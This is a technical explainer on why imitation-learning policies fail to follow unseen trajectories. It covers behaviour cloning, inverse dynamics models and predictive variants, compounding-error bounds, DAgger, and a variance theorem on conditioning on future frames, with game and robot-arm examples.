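# Why imitation policies fail to follow unseen trajectories, and what fine-tuning and future conditioning change

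## The task and the kinds of agent

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts in some environment) learns a task from examples of someone else doing it. The examples are trajectories, recordings of what the demonstrator observed and did from moment to moment. Training on them produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* that the method suits behaviour that is easy to show but hard to express as a numerical reward. These policies often do well on the behaviour in their training recordings but badly when they have to follow a recording of different behaviour.

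One example task comes from *Bleeding Edge*, a third-person multiplayer video game. In its practice level, the Dojo, a player turns sharply left, picks up a health marker, crosses the main floor, climbs a ramp, steers around a box in a corridor, picks up a second health marker, strikes a gong and stops. A recording of this run, which lasts about 36 seconds, contains the video frames and the positions of the controller's two sticks, captured about thirty times a second. The agent must make the same run in the live game, guided by the image on the screen. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) collected thirty human runs of this route for *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* The runs took between 33.8 and 38.3 seconds, so even the human player did not reproduce the run exactly.

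In trajectory following, a stricter form of the task, the agent receives one recording and must stay on its path. Bignell, Choudhury and colleagues studied this form in the same game (*Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game*, 2025).

### Why replaying the button presses fails

The simplest way to reproduce a recorded run, which needs no learning, is to store the controller inputs with their timestamps and send them to the game again. Microsoft's research blog post *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* includes a video of such a replay alongside a human player and a trained agent. The replay looks fine at first, but the game runs on a cloud platform, and random network delays push the inputs out of step with the game until the run fails. The trained agent completes the task under the same conditions.

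Suppose the player held the stick forward for two seconds and then turned left into a corridor. If the forward command arrives a fifth of a second late and the turn arrives on time, the character turns after covering only nine-tenths of the distance to the opening and hits a wall. Every later input was right for a position the character is no longer in, and because the stored inputs don't depend on the picture, they can't correct the error.

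Network delay is only one source of such variation. Bignell and colleagues list firewalls that appear at random, moving platforms and health packs, all of which can change the level between runs. Replay is unreliable in robot simulators too. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) replayed the recorded actions on LIBERO, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The replays completed the task 72.3% of the time on average, but only 57.8% on the suite that chains several subtasks together. *LeanWAM* (2026) uses a release of LIBERO that leaves out the demonstrations that fail on replay.

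### Behaviour cloning

A policy computes each action from the current picture, so a character that reaches a corner late can still turn at the corner. The most common way to train one is behaviour cloning (BC), which treats imitation as supervised learning. Each moment of each recording becomes a training example: the observations up to that moment are the input, and the demonstrator's action is the correct answer. The trained model estimates

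p(action | past),

where "past" includes the present frame. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded actions or, for a model that outputs a single stick position, shrinks the gap between its output and the recorded position. The input contains nothing about the future, and nothing about which of several recorded routes the agent should take.

Textbook versions of BC use only the current state. A single video frame rarely captures the full state, so Schäfer and colleagues gave their game agents three frames spanning one second. In another of Microsoft's videos, the player passes the same spot twice, going straight up a ramp the first time and turning right towards a bridge the second. The correct action depends on which visit it is, and one second of history may not be enough to tell.

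BC goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images and no human driving. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau trained the network to predict a human driver's current steering direction from the camera image. Training required about five minutes of driving at four miles per hour.

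Three problems appeared in that early work. First, a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of recovering from the edge, and a network that drifts has not learned how to return. This is the root of accumulating error. Pomerleau addressed it by adding fourteen shifted and rotated copies of every image, with the steering direction corrected to match. Second, at a fork, the 1988 network could output two widely different directions and swing between them, because a picture of a fork does not contain the destination. Third, on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, the 1990 network came to rely on the ditch. On the way back the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. Accumulating errors, missing information about the wanted behaviour, and unfamiliar surroundings are easy to confuse because all three can take the vehicle off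 its path. A view of the future is most directly relevant to the problem at the fork.

### Inverse dynamics models

If the network at the fork also received the view from a few seconds further along the intended road, the steering direction would follow. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) has this extra input. It takes the current observation and a later one and estimates the action that leads from the first to the second:

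p(action | now, next).

The word "inverse" marks the contrast with a forward model, which takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state.

Learned IDMs came into imitation learning largely because many demonstrations, such as online videos, show what happened without recording the actions. In *Combining Self-Supervised Learning and Imitation for Vision-Based Rope Manipulation* (2017), a Baxter robot learned an IDM from 60,000 of its own interactions with a rope. A person then gave it a sequence of images showing the rope being worked into a shape, and the robot used the IDM to get from each image to the next. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018), the agent trains an IDM by acting at random and learning which actions produce which changes. The IDM then fills in the most probable action at each step of the expert's state sequence, and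 ordinary BC trains a policy on the completed sequence.

The rope robot receives a picture of the future at every step as it acts. Torabi and colleagues use the IDM only to label training data, and their finished policy takes the same inputs as any other BC policy. A system can therefore use an IDM without receiving information about the future when it runs.

Little changes on a screen between one frame and the next. IDM-K, in the terminology of Bignell and colleagues, moves the later observation K steps ahead:

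p(action | now, K steps later).

Their model still outputs only the action to take now, while other designs output a whole sequence of actions. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), for example, an inverse dynamics model (IDM) takes two frames K steps apart and outputs all the joint movements between them.

A larger K gives the agent a more distant frame, which better indicates where the route is heading. But many different sequences of inputs could lead to that frame, and an agent that must make its own prediction of the frame will be less accurate. Schäfer and colleagues trained their game agent with K set to 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26, and gave the model the value of K as an extra input. They expected the longer horizons to improve the encoder, the part of the model that turns images into vectors, by teaching it to ignore irrelevant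 changes in the picture. They used K = 1 in the test runs because they had found that a short horizon usually worked better there.

Bignell and colleagues also widened the input on both sides. Their full model takes ten steps of the agent's own past and ten steps of the future, and each step includes the controller action as well as the image:

p(action | past sequence, future sequence).

A single frame of a game often leaves out something the decision depends on, which is also why Schäfer and colleagues stacked frames.

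### Supplied and predicted futures

To choose an action, an IDM needs a future state as input. In trajectory following, this state comes from the recording. In a predictive inverse dynamics model (PIDM), a state predictor instead predicts it from the current state, without being told the action, and an IDM then computes the action that leads towards it. Like BC, a PIDM as a whole takes in observations and outputs an action. The project page for Microsoft's *PIDM* gives "world action model" as another name for the design. Zhao and colleagues use that name for robot models that combine predicting future scenes with choosing actions, sometimes without producing an explicit picture of the future at run time.

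The same IDM behaves very differently depending on whether its future frame comes from the desired path or from a state predictor. If half the recorded players at a crossroads went left and half went right, a BC policy trained on them gives each direction a probability of one half. This matches the data but doesn't help someone who wants the agent to go left. An IDM given a future frame from the left-hand path will almost certainly go left. But a state predictor trained on the same players predicts the left-hand view half the time and the right-hand view the other half, so an IDM that relies on it goes left with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

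The result holds generally. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, consider a perfect state predictor joined to a perfect IDM. Averaging over all the futures s′ that might follow a state s gives

Σ p(s′ | s) · p(a | s, s′) = p(a | s),

which is exactly the expert's own policy, and exactly what BC would learn from unlimited data. (For continuous states the sum becomes an integral.) So a future predicted from the present alone adds no information about which behaviour somebody wants. It may still help an agent learn from fewer recordings, and that is the advantage Morin and colleagues and Schäfer and colleagues set out to explain. The position changes if the predictor has another input, such as a written instruction. In that case the instruction carries the missing information.

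Supplying an agent with a recorded future can create a mismatch at run time. During training, the past and the future come from the same recording and fit together perfectly. At run time, the past comes from the agent's own actions, including its small mistakes, while the future still comes from the person's recording. An agent that has fallen behind may need an earlier frame than the one matching the elapsed time, and Bignell and colleagues compared four rules for choosing it.

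A predicted future may be wrong in some detail the IDM depends on. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by changing only the source of a fixed IDM's future frames. On LIBERO tasks outside the training data, the IDM succeeded 57.0% of the time with frames from the recordings. With frames generated by two video models, one attempt per task, it succeeded 0.4% and 0.3% of the time. Success rates measured with recorded futures are therefore a very poor guide to how an agent will perform with predicted ones.

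The PIDM that Schäfer and colleagues ran in *Bleeding Edge* falls between the two cases. Its state predictor looks up the current time step in a randomly chosen training demonstration and returns the state recorded K steps later, without using a trained model. That state comes from a human recording of the same route and doesn't depend on where the agent is, so it is closer to a supplied future than the word "predictor" suggests. The lookup also gives the agent an indication of roughly how far along the route it should be, which the BC agent did not have. In their simpler two-dimensional navigation tasks, the predictor instead finds the demonstration state nearest to the agent's own and returns what followed it, so the prediction does depend on where the agent is.

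### What "unseen" can mean

In papers, "unseen" or "held-out" trajectories can mean at least three things. The mildest is a new run of a known behaviour, such as a thirty-first trip up the ramp after training on thirty. The second is a new behaviour in known surroundings, such as a new route on a familiar map. The third is new surroundings, where the images themselves differ from anything in the training data. Zhao and colleagues test the last two separately, using held-out tasks for new behaviours and LIBERO-Plus, which alters features such as the lighting, background and camera position, for new surroundings.

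The line between seen and unseen trajectories is not always clear. Bignell and colleagues' large dataset holds 71,940 trajectories, more than a year of play, all from a map called Sky Garden. Three of their test recordings require the agent to take the correct path at a crossroads on that map. Players in the dataset have probably taken each path before, so what is new is the instruction to take a particular one now, which is the kind of information BC lacks.

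Pretraining is a first round of training on a large, varied dataset. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a small dataset of the target behaviour. A zero-shot test evaluates the model on a behaviour or task it has not been trained on.

Fine-tuning can change how unfamiliar a test trajectory is to an agent. Bignell and colleagues tested their agents on a recording of a route up the ramp in the Dojo. Both the behaviour and the place are new to a model trained only on Sky Garden, but familiar once it has been fine-tuned on thirty near-identical runs of the route. Their agents failed on the route before fine-tuning and followed it afterwards, in the best cases completely, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from learning the route and how much from learning the look of the level.

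## Theory: why a cloned policy leaves the path

A BC policy can predict a player's steering almost perfectly on recorded frames and still fail to get round the course. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple linear policy that steers a car in a racing game from the screen image. It did about as well on recorded frames held back from training as on the training frames, so it had not merely memorised the recordings. The car still left the road three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recordings fixed this.

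Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on the next input. A spam filter's mistake on one email doesn't change which email comes next, but a steering error changes the next image the policy receives. Pomerleau found that this image is often of a kind missing from recordings of good driving. The policy's own mistakes therefore cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts.

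### Where the square comes from

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the expected number of steps a cloned policy spends off the route in a run of T steps, where T is the horizon. The expert (the demonstrator) never leaves the route. On states from the expert's own runs, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the T steps.

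Until its first mistake the agent has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has seen only the kind of states the expert sees. Its chance of making that first mistake at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate at step t on the expert's states. From then on nothing is guaranteed, because the recordings may not show what to do. In the worst case the agent pays for step t and every step after it, T − t + 1 in all. Adding up the possibilities gives

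expected extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = T · εT = εT².

One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake. The other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

Suppose ε = 0.001 and T = 300, which is ten seconds of play at thirty decisions a second. If every mistake affected only its own step, the policy would average εT = 0.3 bad steps per run. The bound is εT² = 90. A policy reaches this bound if it errs only on the first step, in 30% of runs, and then loses all 300 steps of each of those runs. Its error rate still averages 0.001 per step. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers from one, the expected loss is about 41 steps. About 74% of runs then contain no mistake, and the rest fail from the first mistake onward.

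The cost can't exceed the length of the run, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT². The 36-second Dojo run has about 1,080 recorded frames. For a policy that acts on every frame with the same ε, εT² is larger than T, so the theorem no longer rules out complete failure.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to two problems where the cost does grow quadratically, so the square is not an artefact of loose algebra. In one of them, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It receives the correct previous item during training, but its own last output during testing. For ε = 0.001 and T = 300, the formula for that problem gives about 37 mistakes, while the training error would suggest 0.3.

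### DAgger: labels for the states the learner reaches

Pomerleau's shifted road images were an early way to show a network how to get back to the middle of the road. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with ordinary BC on the expert's recordings. The trained policy then acts, and for every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. The agent does not carry out these actions. Instead, the researcher adds them and their states to the existing dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle, finally keeping whichever policy does best on a validation test. If an early policy steers towards the verge, the next dataset contains images of the verge paired with the expert's steering corrections.

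The guarantee changes from εT² to uεT. Here ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove this by considering runs in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Increasing t by one gives the policy one more decision, which adds at most u times its chance of error at that step. Summing over all T decisions gives uεT.

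In the example, if the expert can get back on the route within five steps, u is about 5 and the bound falls from 90 to 1.5. If a mistake is irreversible, such as a fall from a ledge in a game with no retries, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. DAgger also has to keep ε low over a wider range of states than plain BC does, which may be harder for the same network.

In the racing game, Bagnell reports that DAgger quickly reduced failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of labelled examples as BC. But it takes up the expert's time, because a person must keep indicating how they would steer while watching a car that doesn't follow their steering. The number of rounds the proof requires also grows roughly in proportion to uT.

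### When BC does not get worse with length

For years, the growth of error with the square of run length looked like a basic weakness of learning from recordings alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that under certain conditions this quadratic growth disappears without any new labels. The paper studied BC with log loss, which is −log p when the policy gives probability p to the recorded action. The sum of these losses over a run depends on the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training fits whole runs as well as single steps.

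The classical argument bounds the chance of any mistake in a run by adding up the errors at each step, which gives εT. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. With n recorded runs and a set Π of candidate policies, it is at most a constant times log|Π| / n, and T does not appear. If R is the largest total reward a run can earn, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner falls short of the expert by at most

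8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

When the only reward is 1 point for finishing the route, R = 1 and the length of the run does not matter. When every step earns up to 1 point, R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². In that case, if the trained policy has a 1% chance of making any mistake during a 300-step run, it loses at most 3 points on average.

The result depends on three conditions. First, Π must contain the expert's policy. Second, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does. If each step has its own policy, log|Π| grows with T, and so does the loss. Third, the expert must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. If the expert's actions in a given state vary, the loss shrinks only as 1/√n, and when every step earns reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T².

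A human player breaks the third condition and may well break the first. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the runs got longer. But the experts were neural networks with the same architecture as their learners, so the first condition held by design. The gap did widen with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

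When no policy in Π matches the expert, a factor of T generally returns. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concludes that, in the worst case, there is little hope of an efficient method that avoids it. Corrections from the expert can still help even when no policy matches. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but the second move can repair a bad first one. A learner with only recordings must master the hard first move, while DAgger can learn the repair.

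### Continuous actions

These results assume that the learner matches the expert's action exactly with high probability, which is reasonable for discrete actions such as button presses. For continuous actions, such as moving a thumbstick or a robot joint, the learned action will almost always differ slightly from the expert's, so the probability of making any mistake is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful. The relevant question is then how fast these small differences grow.

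Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a cloned policy's errors can grow exponentially even in systems where the effect of any disturbance quickly dies away by itself. In their examples, the expert is smooth and deterministic. A smooth, deterministic policy learned from the expert's recordings can still have a larger error in the live system than on the expert's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. An offset that grows by 2% a step is about 380 times as large after 300 steps.

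The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell which one it is facing. The feedback that stabilises one system destabilises the other. Sending no input would be safe in both, since both settle on their own, but it would not imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates the recordings risks destabilising one of the systems. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a problem of this type, zero input and random input gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors did not accumulate and were eventually smaller than those of every learned policy.

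This worst case has exceptions. Plain BC does well enough if the expert's runs are spread out enough around the route. More complex policies can also avoid the worst case, including those that use action chunking, which means choosing several actions at once and carrying them out before observing again. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

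*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for two of these exceptions. If the system is stable without feedback, long enough action chunks suffice, because offsets die away between corrections. If it is not, adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording lets the data include small deviations and the expert's responses to them, without repeated rounds of labelling. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as iterative methods, and on a simulated humanoid, it sometimes worked better than DAgger.

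Many robot arms meet the stability condition because they receive target positions, and a low-level controller pulls the arm towards each target. A game character that moves at a speed set by the stick doesn't meet the condition. Replaying its stored inputs amounts to executing one chunk as long as the whole run. If the character starts a metre too far to the left, it stays that far off during the replay until it hits something.

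Another approach is to divide the stick's range into bins, which makes the choice discrete again and allows log loss. Rounding to the nearest bin adds an error that more recordings cannot remove. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the policy is smooth.

### Drift and missing intent

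All the guarantees so far compare the learner with the expert on the task that the expert recorded. Suppose a policy has learned the left-hand route through a level so well that ε = 0. The bound εT² is then also zero, but it applies only to the left-hand route. It doesn't limit the error on the right-hand route, where the policy has no training data, so the policy can still fail completely there.

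With as many recordings of the right-hand route added, BC again goes right at the crossroads half the time, even if someone wants it to go left. If the routes split at the first of 300 steps, the error rate averaged over the run is 0.5/300, or about 0.0017, and εT² comes to 150 lost steps. This matches the true average, because half the runs go entirely the wrong way. In the game, the agent follows the right-hand route without mistakes, although these figures look like those of a policy that drifts.

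In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied experts who know something the learner does not. In their simplest test, an expert knows which of five levers is correct, and the learner sees only noisy feedback after each pull. At the first pull the learner can only guess. If the feedback is informative, a learner that trains on its own attempts eventually matches the expert, while BC may go on repeating its first guess. If the feedback is wrong exactly half the time, it carries no information, and no algorithm can find the correct lever. An agent at a crossroads with no goal signal also gets no informative feedback, because the corridor beyond looks the same whichever route the person had in mind.

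Drift and missing intent therefore call for different remedies:

| | Drift | Missing intent |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Small errors lead to states that the recordings lack | What the agent observes does not show which route someone wants |
| After someone puts the agent back on the route | It carries on correctly for a while | It may choose the wrong branch at the next fork |
| Corrective data | Shows the way back | Gives conflicting answers at the fork, unless all of it serves one route |
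| Wider coverage | Helps if it includes off-route states | Adds routes without choosing between them |
| Goal signal | Does little in states unlike the training data | Picks the branch |

With DAgger, corrective labels conflict when experts want different routes. An expert who wants the left-hand route labels an image of the right-hand corridor "turn round", while an expert who wants the right-hand route labels the same image "go on". Training on both sets of labels leaves the choice of route as ambiguous as before. Labelling only for the left-hand route removes the conflict but produces a policy for that route only. Fine-tuning on one route also removes the ambiguity by making the training data consistent. It does less to reduce drift, because thirty clean runs of a route contain few examples of getting back onto it.

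Averaging distinct strategies, which makes a policy steer between two options, can be confused with the distribution shift that a policy causes by its own actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, separates the two problems. Models that keep the strategies apart stop the agent from walking into the wall between two corridors, but they still cannot determine which corridor the person wants.

Coverage matters most when the wanted behaviour is absent from the training data. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the error of policies that face new tasks after training on m tasks with n recordings each. One part of the error shrinks roughly as 1/n and another as √(I/m), where I is how much information about the particular task the demonstrator uses. Doubling the recordings of each task roughly halves the first part but doesn't change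 the second. Halving the second part takes roughly four times as many tasks, or demonstrators who use about a quarter as much information about the task.

To test the latter, Zisselman and colleagues recorded people playing two maze games, with 20 runs on each of 200 levels. Some players saw the whole maze, while others saw only their immediate surroundings and had to explore. Policies trained on the second group's runs did better on new levels, although both kinds of policy received an image of the whole maze and the target. The agent can work out from that image what to do on a new level. At a crossroads in *Bleeding Edge*, it cannot see which way to go, and adding more maps and routes would not change that.

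Coverage is also the natural remedy for unfamiliar surroundings, the third cause of failure. An agent could at least stop when it meets surroundings that its training data doesn't cover. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a theory of cloned policies that abstain partway through a run when the environment responds differently from the training environment.

A goal signal can take many forms. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) trains one agent on many tasks, some of which look alike at the start. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, this shared agent did worse than agents trained on a single task each, which shows how much performance drops when the agent doesn't know the task. Adding the reward to the shared agent's input reduced the problem. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), the ambiguity lies within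 one task. When a robot handles a shirt, an early stage and the finished state can look similar in a single image, so the policy also receives the current subtask in words.

A frame from further along the desired route also indicates the goal, in much more detail than a task's name does. It can reduce the variance of what the model has to learn as well. It helps less once the agent has drifted, because the model must then find the action that leads from an off-route frame to an on-route one, and it can do so reliably only if its training data contained similar pairs.

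## Theory: what knowing the future adds

A frame from further along the route helps most where the recordings show different actions in the same situation. Suppose that at a crossroads the expert turns left half the time and right half the time, and write a left turn as −1 and a right turn as +1. A BC agent outputs a single stick position and learns to minimize the squared difference between that output and the recorded action. Its best output is the average, 0, which sends the character straight ahead into the wall between the two roads. This output is always off by 1, for an average squared error of 1, while always turning right is off by 0 half the time and by 2 the other half, for an average squared error of 2.

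If an IDM also receives a recorded frame from beyond the crossing, it outputs −1 when the frame shows the left-hand road and +1 when it shows the right-hand road, so its error is 0.

### The variance theorem

Schäfer and colleagues proved the general version of this result in the January 2026 preprint of their paper. Let s be the current state, s′ the state K steps later and a the expert's action. Under squared error, the best possible BC output is the mean action E[a | s], and the best possible IDM output is E[a | s, s′]. The error of each is the variance that remains once its inputs are known:

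error of the best BC = E[Var(a | s)]

error of the best IDM = E[Var(a | s, s′)].

Theorem 1 gives the difference between the two errors as

Δ = E[Var(E[a | s, s′])] ≥ 0.

The variance is over the futures s′ that can follow a state s, and the outer average is over the states in the expert's recordings.

The proof uses the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the action in any one state into two parts:

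Var(a | s) = E[Var(a | s, s′)] + Var(E[a | s, s′]).

The first part is the spread of actions among runs that share the same future. The second part is the spread between the mean actions for different futures. If we average both sides over s and subtract the IDM's error from BC's, we get Δ, which can't be negative because it is an average of variances. At the crossroads, the mean action is −1 for one future and +1 for the other, so the second part is 1. Runs with the same future all contain the same turn, so the first part is 0 and the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1.

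The size of Δ depends on the place and on the future frame. Δ is 0 in a corridor where every player pushes the stick straight forward, because the actions don't vary. It is also 0 at the crossroads if the two roads later rejoin and the frame comes from beyond that point, because the frame looks the same for both roads. In Schäfer and colleagues' two-dimensional navigation tasks, the estimated gap was largest around the goals, and the trained IDM's output depended on the future mainly there.

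The theorem covers only single decisions in states from the expert's own runs, so it does not cover drift. It also assumes that s′ is the state that actually followed in the same recording.

### When the future is wrong

For models trained on a finite amount of data, Schäfer and colleagues derive a corollary:

BC's error − IDM's error = Δ + δ + β.

δ is BC's estimation variance minus the IDM's. Estimation variance measures how much a model's output varies with the random set of recordings it trains on. β is BC's squared bias minus the IDM's, where bias is the systematic difference between the trained models' average output and the best possible output. If the two models are otherwise equally good, a state predictor that makes systematic mistakes adds bias to the IDM and makes β negative. Ignoring δ, the IDM keeps its advantage as long as this extra squared bias is smaller than Δ.

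The crossroads example also shows how δ arises. A BC agent trained on n recorded turns outputs the average of n numbers, each −1 or +1, and this average has a variance of 1/n. The variance adds to the agent's expected error, which is 1.1 instead of 1 with ten recordings. The IDM has no such variance once its data contain one turn in each direction, so δ is about 0.1.

A further theorem translates the gap into numbers of recordings. If n is the number of samples that BC needs to reach an error of ε, and m is the number that the IDM needs, then for large samples and unbiased models

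n/m ≈ (F_IDM / F_BC) · (1 + Δ / (ε − E[Var(a | s)])).

F stands for Fisher information, which measures how precisely one training example determines a model's parameters. The ratio of the two is at least 1, because the BC policy is an average of the IDM over possible futures, and averaging cannot add information. The ratio n/m grows without limit as ε approaches the lowest error BC can reach. At the crossroads, BC needs ten recordings to reach an error of 1.1, and no number of recordings would reduce it to 0.9.

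Suppose the IDM trained on true futures, but 10% of the future frames it receives at run time show the wrong side. Each wrong frame makes its output differ from the expert's action by 2, a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 0.4. If 25% of the frames are wrong, the average rises to 1 and the IDM no longer has an advantage over BC.

An IDM whose training frames had the same fault would rely on them less. When 10% of frames are wrong, its best output after a right-hand frame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The error thus depends on the futures used in training as well as on those supplied at run time:

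| Futures in training | Futures at run time | Error if 10% of faulty frames are wrong | If 25% are wrong | If 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BC) | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True | Faulty | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Faulty | Faulty | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Faulty | True | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1 |

The corollary describes the bottom row. In the preprint's formulas, the IDM trains on predicted futures, but its error is an average over true futures. An agent that acts on predictions never receives the true future, so the corollary greatly understates the harm from wrong frames at the crossroads.

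An IDM that trains and acts on equally faulty futures does no worse than BC, because it can learn to ignore them. *ForceWAM* (2026) describes a robot system for tasks involving contact forces that uses a milder form of this idea. The system trains its IDM on recorded futures and randomly removes or distorts some of them to make the IDM less sensitive to imperfect predictions.

### A future guessed from the present

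A state predictor given only the current state can't predict the right frame 90% of the time at this crossroads. Its predictions are unrelated to what any particular expert did, so half of its frames show the wrong side and the error is 2, twice that of BC.

The same thing happens in general. Suppose a perfect predictor draws a future at random from p(s′ | s), and the best IDM acts on it. The output has the right average, E[a | s], but it varies independently of the expert's action, so the two variances add up:

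error = E[Var(a | s)] + Δ.

The IDM's error is lower than BC's by Δ when it is given the true future, but higher by Δ when it is given a future guessed from the present. Retraining the IDM on such guesses can't bring its error below BC's, because its best output is then E[a | s], the same as BC's. In the crossroads example, this output is 0, which sends the agent straight into the wall.

The final version of the paper, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has a revised abstract that is relevant to this problem. The January abstract gave bias as the drawback of predicting the future, described a "bias-variance tradeoff" and referred to conditions on the state predictor's bias. In the final abstract, Schäfer and colleagues give the drawback as "additional bias and variance", call the result simply a tradeoff and no longer tie the conditions to bias. The crossroads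 example shows why variance belongs there, because a random choice of side averages 0, the correct mean action, so all of its extra error is variance. The final abstract also describes the results in the 3D game as an illustration of the theory instead of a validation, although the reported gains are the same.

The final abstract still contains the claim that PIDM's advantage comes from conditioning on the predicted future, which can significantly reduce variance. If the predictor uses only the current state, its prediction doesn't change the variance of the expert's choice, so the reduction could be in the estimation variance of the trained model.

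Microsoft's blog post compares a PIDM to driving in fog when the driver already knows where the road leads, which is information the foggy view doesn't contain. The comparison fits an agent that has a recorded future, or one whose predictor has another input such as an instruction, but not one whose predictor has only the foggy view. The Microsoft project page also makes a narrower claim, that PIDMs use more of the information in each demonstration. That claim is about learning, so it is compatible with the calculation above.

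### Committing to one road

Squared error is a poor measure of success at the crossroads. BC outputs 0, which has a squared error of 1 but hits the wall every time, while an agent that picks a side at random has an average squared error of 2 but always gets through. If either road is acceptable, a PIDM can succeed more often than BC even when it predicts the expert's actions less accurately.

This advantage depends on BC having to output a single number. A BC policy with binned actions can sample a left or right turn at random, so it also takes the character down one of the roads, with the same probabilities as a perfect PIDM. Commitment can therefore explain why a PIDM beats BC with a single output, but not why it would beat BC that can represent several options.

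Schäfer and colleagues analyse only single outputs. They expect the advantage to extend to richer policies because earlier studies found that PIDMs outperformed BC with transformers and with diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually removing noise. Commitment is unlikely to explain PIDMs' lead in those studies.

The agent also has to stick to the side it chose. If the predictor picked a new side at random for every frame, thirty times a second, most of the left and right moves would cancel, and after a second the character would typically have moved only about five frames' worth in one direction. Schäfer and colleagues' lookups avoid this because in *Bleeding Edge* the lookup stays with a single recording, and in the 2D tasks a small move to the left tends to bring up recordings that went left. The IDM trained on recorded futures, which keeps it from predicting the average action.

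### Acting through a video model or labelling videos

Morin and colleagues study a setting with a few recordings that include actions and many videos that don't. A video model trained on the videos can predict future states, and an IDM trained on the recordings can infer the actions that lead to them. The IDM can also label the videos with actions to train a BC policy, as in Torabi and colleagues' method.

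With unlimited videos, both methods give the same policy. When acting through a video model, the model's training loss is lowest when its predictions follow the true distribution p(s′ | s). Drawing a next state from it and then an action from the learned IDM, ĥ, gives the policy

π(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s) · ĥ(a | s, s′).

Each pair of video frames supplies a state s and a next state s′, which also follows p(s′ | s). The IDM labels the pair with an action drawn from ĥ(a | s, s′). The BC policy receives only s and the label. Among examples with the same s, the labels therefore follow exactly the sum above, and the policy minimizes log loss by matching that distribution.

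The two policies share the IDM's mistakes as well. If the IDM mistakes 10% of left turns for right turns but never the reverse, both policies turn right 55% of the time. The proof also assumes that the models are flexible enough and that training finds the best solution. With limited videos the results can differ, and on two robot benchmarks Morin and colleagues found a small advantage for acting through the video model.

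The policy trained on labelled videos does not predict the future when it acts. In the limit, training could therefore give an ordinary policy everything that predicting the future at run time would add. Any advantage over plain BC must come from training, where the IDM may learn more from the few labelled recordings than a BC policy would.

Morin and colleagues also prove that a good IDM leads to a good policy. They measure the difference between two probability distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. With h* for the true IDM, π* for the expert's policy and a perfect video model,

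E[KL(π* ‖ π)] ≤ E[KL(h* ‖ ĥ)].

The proof multiplies both IDMs by the same p(s′ | s). This leaves their ratio unchanged, so the right-hand side becomes the divergence between two joint distributions over the action and the next state. This divergence equals the divergence for the action alone, which is the left-hand side, plus a term for the next state given the action. That term can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

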